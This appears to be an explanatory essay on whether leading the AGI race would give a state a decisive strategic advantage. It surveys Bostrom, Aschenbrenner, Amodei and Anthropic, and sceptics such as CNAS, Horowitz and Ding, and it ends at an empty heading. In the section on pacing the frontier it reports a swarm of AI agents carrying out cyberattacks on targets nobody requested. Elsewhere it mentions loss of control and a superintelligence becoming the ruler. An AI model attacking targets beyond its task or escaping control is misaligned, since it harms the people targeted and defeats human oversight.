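# Decisive strategic advantage and control over rivals as the prize of the AGI race

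## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how it differs from profit

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals so large that its holder could impose its will on all of them. Some people expect the first state or company to build a sufficiently capable AI to gain one. Others think rivals would catch up too soon or could still resist. The question matters before anyone has such a lead, because competitors' answers to it shape what they think they are competing for. A firm that loses a race for customers can stay in business, perhaps quite profitably, but a state that expects the loser to take orders from the winner has a much stronger reason to hurry and to fear whoever is ahead.

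### From AGI to world domination

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it is already here. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every domain.

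The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI research is cognitive work. An AI that can do this research helps build a better AI, which does the research better still, and so on. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the idea of such an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. The feedback could come from better software, better chips and greater capacity to make chips. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies.

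The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". A country that could devastate every rival but could not stop them from devastating it in return would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

A decisive strategic advantage could produce what Bostrom had earlier called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background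 rules and otherwise left people alone.

A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. The holder of a lead may decline to use it, and states could agree to set up a singleton when nobody is ahead. Bostrom saw protection against a lone winner as a reason to set one up in advance, because it might share the benefits more equally than a single state that used a decisive technological lead to seize enormous resources. Rendall and colleagues use the terms of international relations, in which a state with a decisive advantage could take the world from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

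### A lead is relative to rivals

Whether a technology is enough for domination depends on what everyone else has, so no fixed level of technology guarantees it. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be sufficient today. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this to superintelligence in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). He argues that American supremacy does not automatically follow if the United States reaches superintelligence a week before China, because the gap in capabilities matters. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its independence.

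When progress is accelerating, a short delay can mean a wide gap in capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. On Gan's index of capability, the first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A rival on the same path, three months behind, would be only halfway up when the leader finished, rather than five-sixths of the way up as it would be with steady progress. Gan's numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, but they help explain why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about leads of a few months. Leads of that size are ordinary. According to Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7*, the front-runner was a few months to a few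 years ahead in the historical projects that Bostrom looked at.

A capability gap between AI systems gives a decisive strategic advantage only if it is also a gap between the parties who control them. Grace describes an AI whose copies together far outperform the rest of humanity, while different owners around the world use those copies for their own ends. In that scenario, the technology transforms the world, but nobody dominates it.

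Writers disagree about how long the gap must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale's definition is easier to check. It requires the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Bostrom, by contrast, kept the ability to dominate separate from the willingness to do it. His approach seems better, because rivals have to plan around what the leader could do under its next government as well as its present one.

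### Winning and winning cheaply

Delaney distinguishes between being able to prevail and being able to do so with little loss. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its objectives against any adversary. A state with an "overwhelming strategic advantage" can achieve them with negligible loss to itself. If the United States had a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, it could disempower China but might still choose not to, since the confrontation would divert resources from its own explosive growth and forfeit the gains from trade. If part of China's nuclear arsenal survived, American cities would also be at risk.

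The early Cold War is a partial precedent. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower objected because of the deaths it would cause, and Pimpale quotes him as saying there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". It is uncertain whether the United States could have imposed its will on the Soviet Union even by fighting such a war.

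Better planning would probably reduce such losses but not eliminate them. According to an analysis in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an AGI might in principle identify the route through prepared enemy defences that minimises losses, but an attacker taking it would still suffer significant ones.

Writers disagree about whether a decisive advantage is possible partly because some of them include a limit on harm to the holder in the definition. Patell and Guest require the holder to have reduced the expected harm from retaliation below unacceptably disastrous levels. A state that was sure to defeat its rival but likely to lose several cities in the process could have a decisive strategic advantage under Delaney's definition but not under theirs.

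There are three claimed routes from a lead in AI to dominance:

- **Military:** the leader develops new weapons, cyberattacks or defences that leave its rivals unable to fight back.
- **Economic:** the leader's growth feeds on itself until nobody can catch up, a position that RAND, the American research organisation, calls a decisive economic advantage.
- **Political:** the leader uses AI to run influence operations so effective that it can steer other countries' publics and governments from within.

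The routes can combine, and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, expects superintelligence to bring both military and economic superiority.

### Money, status and control

A decisive strategic advantage differs from large profits, though political language often conflates the two. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Pimpale quotes it, describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". That could mean only selling most of the world's chips and models, rather than using AI to dominate other countries and decide what they may do.

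The prize can be divided into money, status and control. Money here includes profits, tax revenue and economic growth, and the total can rise for everyone at once. Status depends on rank, so its total cannot rise. *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (2013) describes contests for status in which a player gains when others are in lower classes and loses when others are in higher ones. If each player gets one point for every rival below and loses one for every rival above, three players in a strict order score 2, 0 and −2. These scores add up to zero, and would still do so if all three players became ten times richer.

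Control is the power to decide what others may do, even against their will. Like status, it is a positional good, because one party can have more of it only if another has less. But losing control changes the loser's life more than losing status does, because the loser then has to obey.

Control is harder to share than profit. Suppose a sister and a brother inherit a bakery, and she gets 60% of the shares and the final say. In a year when the bakery distributes 100,000 euros, he gets 40,000, and in a better year they both get more. But she can't give him 40% of her power to decide whether to sell the building. If he can block the sale, she no longer decides alone, and if he can't, he has no share in the decision, however much money he receives.

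A ruler stands in the same relation to a subject. The ruler can pay the subject a generous pension and remain the ruler. The power to stop the pension is different, because whatever real part of it the subject receives is a part that the ruler no longer has. (The ruler could instead promise never to stop it, but then there is a commitment problem: the ruler could later break the promise without penalty.)

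In practice, money, status and control overlap. Bostrom's singleton can levy taxes, so control brings money, and money buys a good deal of influence. They are worth separating because economic growth increases only the money.

### Contests and the prize spread

Economists call this kind of competition a contest. *An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for one or more prizes through costly actions. Examples include lawsuits, elections, patent races and wars. Contestants spend resources to determine who will own something, whereas people in ordinary trade exchange things they already own. Each contestant bears the cost of its effort whether it wins or loses. In the simplest version, a contestant's expected payoff is the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of the effort.

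That version leaves the loser with nothing, which hides an important point. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen brought it out in a model of pay within firms, *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1979). Two workers compete, and the one with the higher output, which depends partly on investment in skill and partly on luck, receives W₁. The other receives a smaller prize, W₂. If P is the probability of winning and C is the cost of the investment, each worker expects

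P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂ − C.

Suppose that a worker can raise P by one percentage point through extra effort. The expected gain is one hundredth of the prize spread, W₁ − W₂, and the worker will make the effort only if this gain outweighs it. Adding the same amount to both prizes makes the workers richer without giving either of them more reason to try harder. Lazear and Rosen conclude that the levels of the prizes affect only whether people enter the contest and how much they can expect to gain from it.

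A contest with a smaller total payout can give a stronger incentive to win if the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one contest pays 1,000 to the winner and 990 to the loser, while another pays 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 0.10 in the first contest and 1 in the second. The second contest therefore gives ten times as strong an incentive, although it pays out 100 in total and the first pays out 1,990.

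Luck weakens the incentive, because the same effort then adds less to the chance of winning. Rosen found that in tournaments with several rounds, the chance of reaching later, better-paid rounds also motivates players early on. Only in the final does the incentive come entirely from the difference between winning and losing. Similarly, AI companies might compete hard for a modest lead today because it keeps them in the running for a much larger prize.

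For AGI, the argument means that a benefit a country would receive whether it won or lost, such as cheaper medicine, gives it no reason to race, because it doesn't change the spread between winning and losing. Gan models AI labs in a similar way, separating the value each lab keeps whoever leads from a prize that only the winner takes. Control widens the spread because the winner gains power over others and the loser may fall well below its present position. In Delaney's version of the fear, the Chinese Communist Party loses power entirely or China ceases to be a great power. So even if AGI made every country rich, they could still have a reason to fight over it if it also left one of them in charge.

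Competitors respond to how large they believe the gap between winning and losing is. Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible, but they warn that foreign governments might fear an American one enough to consider preventive war.

### Where the four views divide

Some people argue that a clear lead would bring dominance, so their own side must win it. Their argument depends on the lead lasting, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes their claim that beyond a certain point the leader could maintain or even widen it indefinitely. The argument also depends on the leader being able to use its lead against opponents who can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

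If either of these conditions fails, sceptics are right to doubt that a lead in AI would become dominance. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, which may be hard to establish.

Critics who say that racing for dominance defeats its own purpose can accept that dominance is possible. They worry that a frightened rival might attack first, or that the winner might lose control of the superintelligence it has built, which, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "might itself become the hierarch".

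Finally, some people think the gains from AGI are large enough to share, and their view depends heavily on why states and their leaders want control. If they want it mainly as a means to wealth and safety, abundance and a secure settlement could remove most of the reason to race, but economic growth alone will not satisfy any who want power over others for its own sake.

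## The view that a clear lead would bring dominance and must be won

People who want their own side to win the AGI race usually believe that a clear lead would bring dominance and that at least one possible winner would use that power terribly, so they see coming second as a disaster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known early version of this view in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Parts of it are now out of date, but he explains more of the steps between a better AI and dominance than most later advocates do.

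### From automated research to military superiority

Aschenbrenner begins by imagining billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft soon after.

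Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots can do physical work, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3%. Such a boom would let the leader build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and within years no military without superintelligence could compete.

Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many troops to dislodge an entrenched defender. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but it had a technological lead that Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years, in guided munitions, sensors, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours.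 The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if military technology advances at over ten times its usual pace, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be worth at least as much as the coalition's lead.

The Gulf War shows that better technology can beat greater numbers, but it supports only part of the argument that a lead in AGI would bring dominance. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a lead in research gives no military advantage until someone manufactures the results. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power, which is probably the most disputed step in his argument. And the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait without taking control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another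 twelve years.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be enough to bring dominance if the intelligence explosion is very fast. The first superintelligences could perhaps shut down older militaries by hacking them, or threaten enemy leaders with small swarms of drones. This version of the argument doesn't require an industrial boom first, but it relies more on abilities that nobody has yet seen.

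He also wants a lead for safety. If the United States were only two months ahead, he expects it would rush through the intelligence explosion without checking whether it could control its own AI. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months on extra safety work and still be ahead.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same breathing space. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. Cheating on an agreement to hold back AI would be far more tempting if a secret crash programme could bring dominance within months. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept rules on safety and non-proliferation. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and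 promise not to interfere in China's affairs, though it would by then be able to break that promise.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a more collective version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in "powerful AI". By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

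Amodei called his strategy an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it would harm American security. Arena Magazine's more sympathetic *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* also describes long-term Western hegemony as a possible result of the future Amodei envisions. According to a hostile account in Current Affairs, the coalition is only meant to keep the autocracies in check. But a coalition strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to run the world.

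Chinese progress seems to have made Amodei more insistent. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, ChinaTalk quoted him as saying that the models made chip export controls "even more existentially important". In its statement on that year's Paris AI summit, Anthropic asked that the next summit address the need for democracies to keep the lead.

By May 2026, Anthropic was proposing in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most capable models. They would do this mainly by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Aschenbrenner had expected China to make good enough chips within a few years, and thought that electricity and construction, at which China excels, would be the tighter limit. Anthropic instead thinks a shortage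 of chips is what holds the Chinese labs back.

Anthropic expects a lead in AI to grow and to spread to other technologies. A lab with more compute (the chips that train and run AI) can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its models can then help build their successors. The same models would speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. A government could deploy a new AI capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drones "in weeks, not years".

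The lead Anthropic describes falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic claims that a lead would let democracies shape the rules for AI and obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing competition over who has the best models, who adopts AI fastest at home, who supplies the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. It allows that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it adopted and exported them faster. Still, Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and a Chinese official who reads that phrase may not be very reassured that Anthropic expects the competition to continue.

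### Slowing down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei changed his advice about speed and asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By then, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

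In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, describes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them, and Amodei fears that China would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

On this view, a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, which may not be enough time for that work. The company hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be roughly enough, so Amodei can consistently ask for slower progress at home and stricter chip controls abroad.

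Critics have attacked the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it concedes too much to China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. But even he would have the United States resume if China refused, going as slowly as it could without losing.

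Amodei rejects a pause, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that people who expect pacing to let China win the race overestimate what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. On who would gain if everybody slowed down, Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

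### American officials on winning

Officials have made the case more bluntly and in much less detail. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned at a congressional hearing that China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025), though Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain of the AI contest, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

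President Trump gave the shortest version of this view in September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay on pacing: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He didn't say what the winner wins, so the remark is as ambiguous as the phrase "global dominance" in his administration's AI Action Plan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* critically summarizes the common belief among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins because it will use the advantage for strategic gain. The summary doesn't explain how the advantage would produce that gain.

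Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason to stay ahead in May 2026, when he told CNBC that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails for AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His argument is close to Anthropic's idea of favourable terms, but it relies on his own reading of Chinese motives, and China might have wanted such talks anyway.

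### Wanting to lead and fearing a rival's rule

A country might race because it wants to dominate others or because it fears being dominated. Both motives widen the gap in value between winning and losing, so both can make a country race equally hard. But a country that fears domination responds very differently to an offer of peace than one that wants to dominate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightened country values its present position at 0, dominating its rival at 5 and being dominated at −100. An ambitious country values the same outcomes at 0, 100 and −5. For both, winning is worth 105 more than losing. A reliable treaty under which nobody dominates anybody is worth 0 to each. If the odds of winning are even, racing is worth −47.5 to the frightened country before counting the expense of the race, so it should sign. Racing is worth 47.5 to the ambitious country, which will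 refuse unless the race is very expensive.

Aschenbrenner argues mostly from fear. He says he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and points to its record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong as a reason not to risk letting it win. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but robot forces programmed to obey one leader could make a dictatorship permanent. Yet he also wants the United States to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, and he admits that anyone who held superintelligence would find it hard to resist crushing opposition. His safeguard against American abuse of that power is the constitutional tradition of the country's founders, which seems weak if a leader no longer has to persuade soldiers and police.

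Amodei's recent writing also relies mainly on fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and reports that he names AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk. Anthropic mixes the two motives in its May paper, warning that AI could carry out repression without human enforcers but also wanting democracies to set the rules for everybody. Krishnamoorthi and Bessent both argue from fear. In the article on Banks's website, Bessent warns that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead. Trump's boast, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "[w]e are leading China, and all others" sounds much more like a wish to lead.

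The Chinese government would find it hard to tell whether US policymakers were acting out of fear or ambition, because either motive would lead them to restrict China's access to chips and try to stay ahead.

### From a better model to domination

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He calls Amodei's move from "China might lead in AI" to "China could dominate democracies" an "incomplete link chain".

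"Leading in AI" could mean many things, and different countries could be ahead in each. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. AI-driven drones also need minerals, components, energy, factories and trained units, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. Bauschard thinks a difference in capability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American weapons and infrastructure with AI that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from, he would count that as a serious strategic advantage. Even then, he would want to know whether China could use the capability at scale and whether the advantage would outlast the next model release.

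Anthropic has an example that comes close to meeting his test. Its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. This specific capability would have changed what China could do to the United States, but it falls far short of domination. The advantage also might not have lasted, since defenders can use the same kind of model to repair their software.

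The best general reply starts from compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real edge over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, compute can increasingly be used as labour. A country with more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments, and can put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the military. This fills one of the gaps Bauschard identifies, because AI could increasingly do the engineering, logistics and software integration. The argument still needs something like Aschenbrenner's robot-driven boom to supply the minerals and factories.

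But this reply makes a Chinese lead look less frightening. A Chinese lab that released the world's best model would still have about a ninth of America's compute to run it on. If power comes from the amount of AI a country can run, China would find it hard to turn that lead into domination without first closing the gap in chips. Parrack concludes that the United States can probably slow down safely, though its advantage could weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not.

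## The view that a lead in AI would not become dominance over rivals

A country that could run far more AI than its rivals would still have to get something useful out of it. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips. In a day, those chips could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet Pruet and colleagues thought this capacity had not changed the foundations of national power, either because AI was not yet good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use so much output.

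The best argument against dominance does not require doubting that AGI is near, though sceptics often do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supposes that AGI exists or is about to. It argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate by building it. The state that had AGI would still need to "translate technological capability into wealth, power, and influence". The AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, a brilliantly designed interceptor is of limited use if it costs fifty times as much as the drone it shoots down.

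CNAS still treats AGI as important. It wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. These would be odd recommendations if AGI couldn't shift the balance of power, though the second assumes that a follower could undo a lead.

CNAS names five ways AGI could shift that balance: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects. It thinks all of them have limits.

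### Growth and influence

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* accepts that automating intelligence might speed up economic growth, which has averaged about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. But it expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. These are steps that AI can't speed up and that hold up the rest of the work. For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but the productivity of computer users has grown far less than that.

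Suppose a bridge takes eight months to design and get approved and two months to build. If the leader's AI handles design and approval in a day, the bridge still takes about 61 days. If a rival's much worse AI needs a week, the rival's bridge takes about 67. The leader's AI is seven times as fast, but its bridge opens only six days earlier. Weak links therefore slow everybody down and also shrink the difference that better AI makes.

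A country that tried to use its lead in AI to influence people elsewhere would face competition and distrust. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that states and other groups already use AI to mass-produce propaganda and spread it with bots, and that this has caused a crisis of trust. The leader's propaganda might be better, but it would reach people who believe less of what they see. The Soufan Center also found that chatbots sometimes link to material from foreign influence operations, so a country could build the world's most popular model and still have it spread a rival's message. An AGI might be persuasive enough to overcome this distrust, but a government that feared this could block it, as China already blocks many foreign services.

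### Armed forces and the problem of adoption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has examined why good military technology goes unused. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) is about specific uses of AI, mostly around nuclear weapons, rather than AGI, but several of the obstacles he describes would apply to AGI too. At first people tend to expect too much of a new technology and overlook its errors. Later there can be a "trust gap", when the technology has become better than its users believe. Militaries are often cautious about new capabilities, and Horowitz says the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

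His example of mobile missile launchers shows how many steps separate knowing something from being able to act on it. AI might combine images from drones and other sensors to find a launcher. The attacker then has to send the location to a weapon, fire it and hit the launcher before it drives away, and do the same for every other launcher across a large country. Better pattern recognition helps mainly with finding the launchers. Tracking submarines would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

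Horowitz also points out that Robert Fulton proposed the submarine to the British Admiralty about a century before German submarines proved its worth in the First World War. This delay is weaker evidence of military conservatism than it looks, because Fulton's submarine ran on hand cranks and a useful one needed better engines, batteries and torpedoes. An AGI that could invent those missing parts might have greatly shortened the delay.

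Others put the main difficulty inside the armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it, and compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) conclude in a RAND report that the American military might need to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

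But slow adoption doesn't by itself cancel a lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI and takes two years to get a new capability into its armed forces. If its rival also takes two years, the leader still fields the capability six months earlier. If the rival takes only one year, it fields the capability six months before the leader. So sceptics need to show that the leader would adopt AI more slowly than its rivals, or that the delay would give those rivals time to copy the technology or prepare a defence.

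The evidence on how quickly militaries adopt AI is mixed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has complained that the department historically under-deployed AI. The department now plans to put commercial language models on its classified networks. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), notes that American forces were already using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. In February 2026, Horowitz himself published *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* with Lauren Kahn for CFR. Adoption could outpace diplomacy and still be slow, but the claim that militaries adopt AI slowly is probably too simple.

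Rivals may also get enough of the technology to resist. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, calls the conflict with Iran America's first taste of an era in which cheap drones and AI help smaller states "punch above their weight". In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that few of the missiles and attack drones now spreading worldwide match an American Tomahawk, but that the number of countries with some kind of precision weapon matters enormously. This shows that a weaker side can inflict damage on a country with much better AI, but not what would happen if the gap were as wide as Aschenbrenner expects. A rival with nuclear weapons, a case the political scientist James Fearon considers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), could inflict far more damage.

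### Losing control and losing support

The fourth mechanism on CNAS's list, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, could reduce the leader's power. A government that can't rely on its AGI has to either keep it away from weapons and power grids, which wastes much of the lead, or connect it without knowing whether it will behave as intended. Keeping AGI out of important systems limits both the benefit it can bring and the damage it can do. A state that hurried to turn AGI into power would give up some of that protection.

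The last mechanism is political. In the United States, private companies build the leading models, and the government can't assume they will do what it wants. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while still relying on its model in Iran. CNAS also worries that AGI could weaken social cohesion, and it recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

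These political limits look easier to overcome than the physical ones. A government that believed world dominance was within reach could probably force a company to cooperate and could use some of the new wealth to calm the public. China's government already has a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces.

### How great powers rose

The best historical support for the sceptics comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he asks how industrial revolutions changed which country led the world economy. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, than on inventing and dominating the newest industries, which is a common explanation.

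One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany had the world's best chemical industry and made most of its synthetic dyes, and American science was well behind. Yet the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this largely to machine tools, which let factories cut metal so precisely that parts of the same kind were interchangeable. American manufacturers used the method for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Many important early machine tools were British, but American manufacturers didn't need to have invented them all. The country had a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers and common standards for things like screws.

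Applied to AI, this supports Anthropic's concession that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster. Chinese policy seems to follow a similar logic. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. It is less clear that China is good at spreading technology. An essay reposted by Vandenbroeck suggests that China may be ahead of the United States in adopting and using robots, but Ding argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

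Ding's theory explains economic leadership over decades and does not directly address whether a sudden lead could force rivals to submit. Dominating a single industry can also matter in a war. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates after 1914, German chemists' method of making ammonia from nitrogen in the air kept the army supplied with explosives. Germany fought a richer coalition for four years before it lost.

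### Why AGI might be different

People who expect a lead in AI to become dominance reply that none of these earlier technologies could do its own research or supply its own labour. Factory owners at first used electricity only to replace the central engine that drove all their machines. The big gains came later, after engineers had redesigned factories around many small motors. They argue that AGI could do this kind of redesign itself. And if America rose because it had plenty of mechanical engineers, a country that can run millions of artificial engineers may not have to wait a generation to train human ones.

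This reply also weakens the argument from weak links. Suppose the leader in the bridge example gets robots that build in 2 days what used to take 2 months. Its bridge now takes 3 days, while the rival's still takes 67. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the general point about growth, calling the standard forecast of slow growth "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". If AI automated the whole economy, most economists' forecasts would be too low by a factor of about ten. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. RAND models the separate question of whether the lead would widen, tracking gaps in deployment and hardware as well as in the quality of the technology.

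Faster research would also disrupt military planning. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. By then, navies would have submarines designed to hide from sensors that were long obsolete.

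The reply is more convincing about labour than about permission and trust. If AI and robots can do every job, a shortage of engineers or builders can't hold the leader back for long, and historical rates of diffusion are a poor guide. But even if an AGI can write a test plan for a new weapon in an afternoon, a minister still has to believe the results, and the enemy will be trying to make them wrong. Fear could shorten that step, as it often does in wartime, but governments would then risk fielding weapons that don't work as expected.

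### What to watch for

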